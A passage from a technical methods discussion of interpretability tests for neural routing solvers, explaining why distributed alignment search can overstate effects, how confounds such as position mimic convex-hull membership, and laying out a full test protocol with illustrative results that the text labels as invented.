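For a candidate's score after LEHD's last decoder layer, both formulas are exact, because the readout is linear and $\mathbf{w}$ is its list of weights. The second effect is largest when $\mathbf{d}$ lies halfway between $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol\Delta$, where it equals

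$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\boldsymbol\Delta + \|\mathbf{w}\|\,\|\boldsymbol\Delta\|\right).$$

The effect of the best direction is never less than that of the whole vector. With $\boldsymbol\Delta = (1,0)$ and $\mathbf{w} = (1,1)$, the whole vector has an effect of 1 and the best direction has an effect of 1.21. With $\mathbf{w} = (0,1)$, the effects are 0 and 0.5, which is the illusion again. A training objective that rewards larger effects will push the direction towards this maximum, whether or not the new direction isolates the feature any better.

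The inflation is large. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 language tasks, published DAS scores are typically two to three times those for exchanging the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 places inside six small language models where exchanging the whole vector had no clear effect, even in combination with another part of the sentence. DAS produced an effect at 4,300 of them. A newer objective, which trains the direction to reproduce the source run's full output probabilities, did so at 3,720. But when they trained the direction to match the whole vector's effect instead of maximising its own, most of the excess disappeared.

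The proposed check is easy to apply to routing. The experimenter measures the effect of exchanging the whole vector and reports the direction's effect as a fraction of it. Any excess over the whole vector's effect should not count as evidence about the network. If the direction has an effect and the whole vector has none, the result isn't evidence that the solver uses that component. A fraction below 1 doesn't count against the claim that the component carries the feature, since the rest of the vector may carry other things that differ between the two inputs.

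Interchange accuracy can hide the fact that a direction has a larger effect than the whole vector. If the whole vector already produces the predicted choice for every pair, a direction with three times the effect also scores 100%. A study should therefore report the change in the logit gap as well as the accuracy.

### Activations the network never produces

Rejecting every patch that produces a vector the network never computes by itself would be too strict, because almost any exchange of part of a vector creates a new combination. The patched vector $(0.5, 0.5)$ in the illusion is one such vector, but patching the toy network that copies its input also produces one. That network only produces vectors of the form $(x, 0, x)$, and patching the third value from its run on input 5 into its run on input 1 gives $(1, 0, 5)$.

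Later layers should respond to the new combination of inserted and retained values as they would to an ordinary one. If the inserted value contradicts what the rest of the network retains, the patch causes the spoofing that Li and Janson describe. For example, if a researcher takes the value along the hull direction from a node in a corner and puts it into a node at the centre of the square, the patched vector describes a node that is both surrounded by other points and outermost. Uniform 100-node instances almost never contain such a node, so the resulting score is weak evidence about ordinary routing. The contradiction is slight if the donor is the same node in a copy of the instance where it has only just dropped off the hull.

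A second check is to trace how the effect reaches the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz repeated their patches with all later attention weights frozen at their unpatched values. In one film review, patching a DAS direction at a single word had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole vector, and freezing attention removed 89% of the direction's effect. Patching the direction mostly changed how strongly later positions attended to that word, which patching the whole vector hardly did. The same comparison would suit the steering experiment of Askari and colleagues, where the push on later stops can reach the two leading candidates only through attention. If the push works by making those candidates attend to the pushed nodes far more than they ever do in ordinary states, the experiment is weak evidence about LEHD's normal planning.

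### Features that vary together in routing

These checks don't help if the donors differ in the wrong feature. On a uniform instance, about 12 of 100 nodes are on the convex hull. These nodes lie near the square's edges, and they have fewer neighbours than other nodes because one side of them is empty. A component that responds to either property will look like a hull detector. Raw accuracy is also misleading, since a probe that always predicts "not on the hull" is right about 88% of the time.

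Narad and colleagues propose testing whether a feature still predicts the solver's choice after controlling for coordinates. That is a good start, but a regression on $x$ and $y$ won't remove a curved dependence on the distance from the nearest edge. It is safer to match each hull node with an interior node in another instance, within 0.02 of the same position and with a similar number of neighbours within 0.1. A probe that relies on position or density should then do no better than chance.

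Future stops tend to be near the vehicle and near one another, so they need the same kind of matching, as in the comparison with mirror-image nodes proposed for the steering experiment.

When two tours are almost equal in length, moving a node slightly can also change the best next stop, and any competent solver may change its choice as a result. Every tour uses two edges at a node, so moving the node by 0.02 changes the length of any tour by at most 0.04, or about 0.5% of the best length for 100 nodes. That is rarely enough to change the best next stop when one tour is clearly shorter. An exact solver should process both versions of the instance so that the test can leave out pairs where the best next stop differs.

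The same bound is a reason to doubt that a good solver would respond sharply to hull membership. Tour lengths change smoothly as a node crosses the hull's boundary, so a solver that estimates them well gains little from a yes-or-no label. It may instead represent a graded quantity, such as how far a node sticks out beyond the line between its neighbours. Researchers should decide before the experiment whether they are testing for the label or the graded quantity.

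### A complete test for hull membership

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has produced a boundary feature in an AM-style encoder, with unit direction $\mathbf{d}$. The claim is that $\mathbf{d}$ carries hull membership and that the solver prefers a candidate more when it is on the hull. The direction stays fixed throughout and is not trained on the effect of a patch.

The test begins with a probe whose only input is the projection $\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{h}_i$. The researcher compares its AUC on matched nodes with that of a full linear probe on an untrained encoder. The AUC over all nodes is not very informative, because position and density alone might be enough to reach 0.93.

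Next come the small moves. Candidate $i$ is the hull node from the earlier example, at (0.5, 0.04) between corners at (0.2, 0.05) and (0.8, 0.05). Four edits separate membership from position:

| Edit | Position of $i$ | Is $i$ on the hull? |
|---|---|---|
| Move $i$ inward to (0.5, 0.06) | Changes by 0.02 | No |
| Move $i$ outward to (0.5, 0.02) | Changes by 0.02 | Yes |
| Lower both corners to a height of 0.03 | Unchanged | No |
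| Slide both corners 0.02 towards the middle | Unchanged | Yes |

If the solver responds only to position, the inward and outward moves should have roughly equal and opposite effects. The third edit is the most useful because it takes $i$ off the hull without moving it.

The researcher runs the solver on the original and the edited copy along the same forced route, with $i$ and both corners still unvisited. The exchange then replaces only the component along $\mathbf{d}$ in the original run:

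$$\mathbf{h}_i \leftarrow \mathbf{h}_i + \mathbf{d}\,\mathbf{d}^{\mathsf T}(\mathbf{h}_i' - \mathbf{h}_i),$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i'$ comes from the edited copy. A second run exchanges the whole of $\mathbf{h}_i$ for comparison. A third set of runs pushes $\mathbf{h}_i$ by the same length along 200 random directions, drawn to follow the natural variation of node vectors and made perpendicular to $\mathbf{d}$.

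For the decision test, the researcher uses one state from each of 400 instances, so that the observations are independent. In every state, the solver ranks $i$ first, less than 0.3 points ahead of its closest rival. Half of the copies have lowered corners, and the other half have corners shifted sideways. Before the test, the researcher writes down the prediction that the exchange will make the solver switch to the rival in the first half and keep $i$ in the second.

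The last step repeats the decision test on a second distribution with the same $\mathbf{d}$. Narad and colleagues suggest clusters, rings and layouts like road networks, and the seven distributions that Askari and colleagues used to compare solvers would also work. Points scattered inside a randomly placed triangle are especially helpful because an edge of the hull can run through the middle of the square. The solver's optimality gap on the second distribution needs reporting too, since a failed test may only mean that the solver performs poorly there. Changing the instance size is a further check. The hull has about 10 nodes out of 50 and about 14 out of 200, so a cut-off on the projection that suits 100 nodes may be wrong for other sizes, but the AUC is unaffected.

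All the numbers in the next table are invented to show how the test might turn out for two solvers. Changes are in $i$'s logit lead over its rival, and negative values mean that $i$ became less attractive.

| Invented measurement | Required in advance | Result that passes | Result that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, all nodes | – | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| AUC, matched nodes (untrained encoder: 0.61) | Above 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
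| No patch: $i$ moved inward / outward | Inward at least three times larger | −0.62 / +0.09 | −0.37 / +0.35 |
| Exchange after inward move: direction / whole vector | 50% to 100% of the whole | −0.45 / −0.55 | −0.31 / −0.34 |
| Random pushes of equal length, 95th percentile | Smaller than the direction's effect | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Exchange after lowering the corners: direction / whole vector | 50% to 100% of the whole | −0.41 / −0.50 | −0.01 / −0.04 |
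| Interchange accuracy, uniform instances | Above 75% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Interchange accuracy, triangles | Above 70% | 81% | 50% |

The passing result of 87.5% might consist of 158 switches in the 200 pairs with lowered corners and 192 unchanged choices in the other 200. This would justify saying that, in this trained solver, the direction carries hull membership and close decisions depend on it. It wouldn't show that the solver stores membership nowhere else, or that membership matters in the many states where one candidate is far ahead.

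In the failing result, the direction carries closeness to the edge of the square, which the solver uses, rather than hull membership. An outward move has almost the same effect as an inward move, in reverse, and $i$ dropping off the hull without moving has no effect on the solver. A study that left out these two tests would report a hull detector, because the probe does well over all nodes, exchanging the direction after an inward move reproduces nine tenths of the whole vector's effect, and at most a few random pushes come close.

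Other outcomes call for narrower claims. If the direction passes on uniform instances but falls to 50% on triangles, it may carry a proxy for membership that works only on the solver's training distribution. If the effect grows steadily as $i$ moves from well outside the line between the corners to well inside it, with no sharp change at the line, the direction carries the graded quantity rather than the label. If the exchange after lowering the corners gave −0.41 for the direction but about 0 for the whole vector, the patch would have created the effect, and the high interchange accuracy would not be evidence against this.
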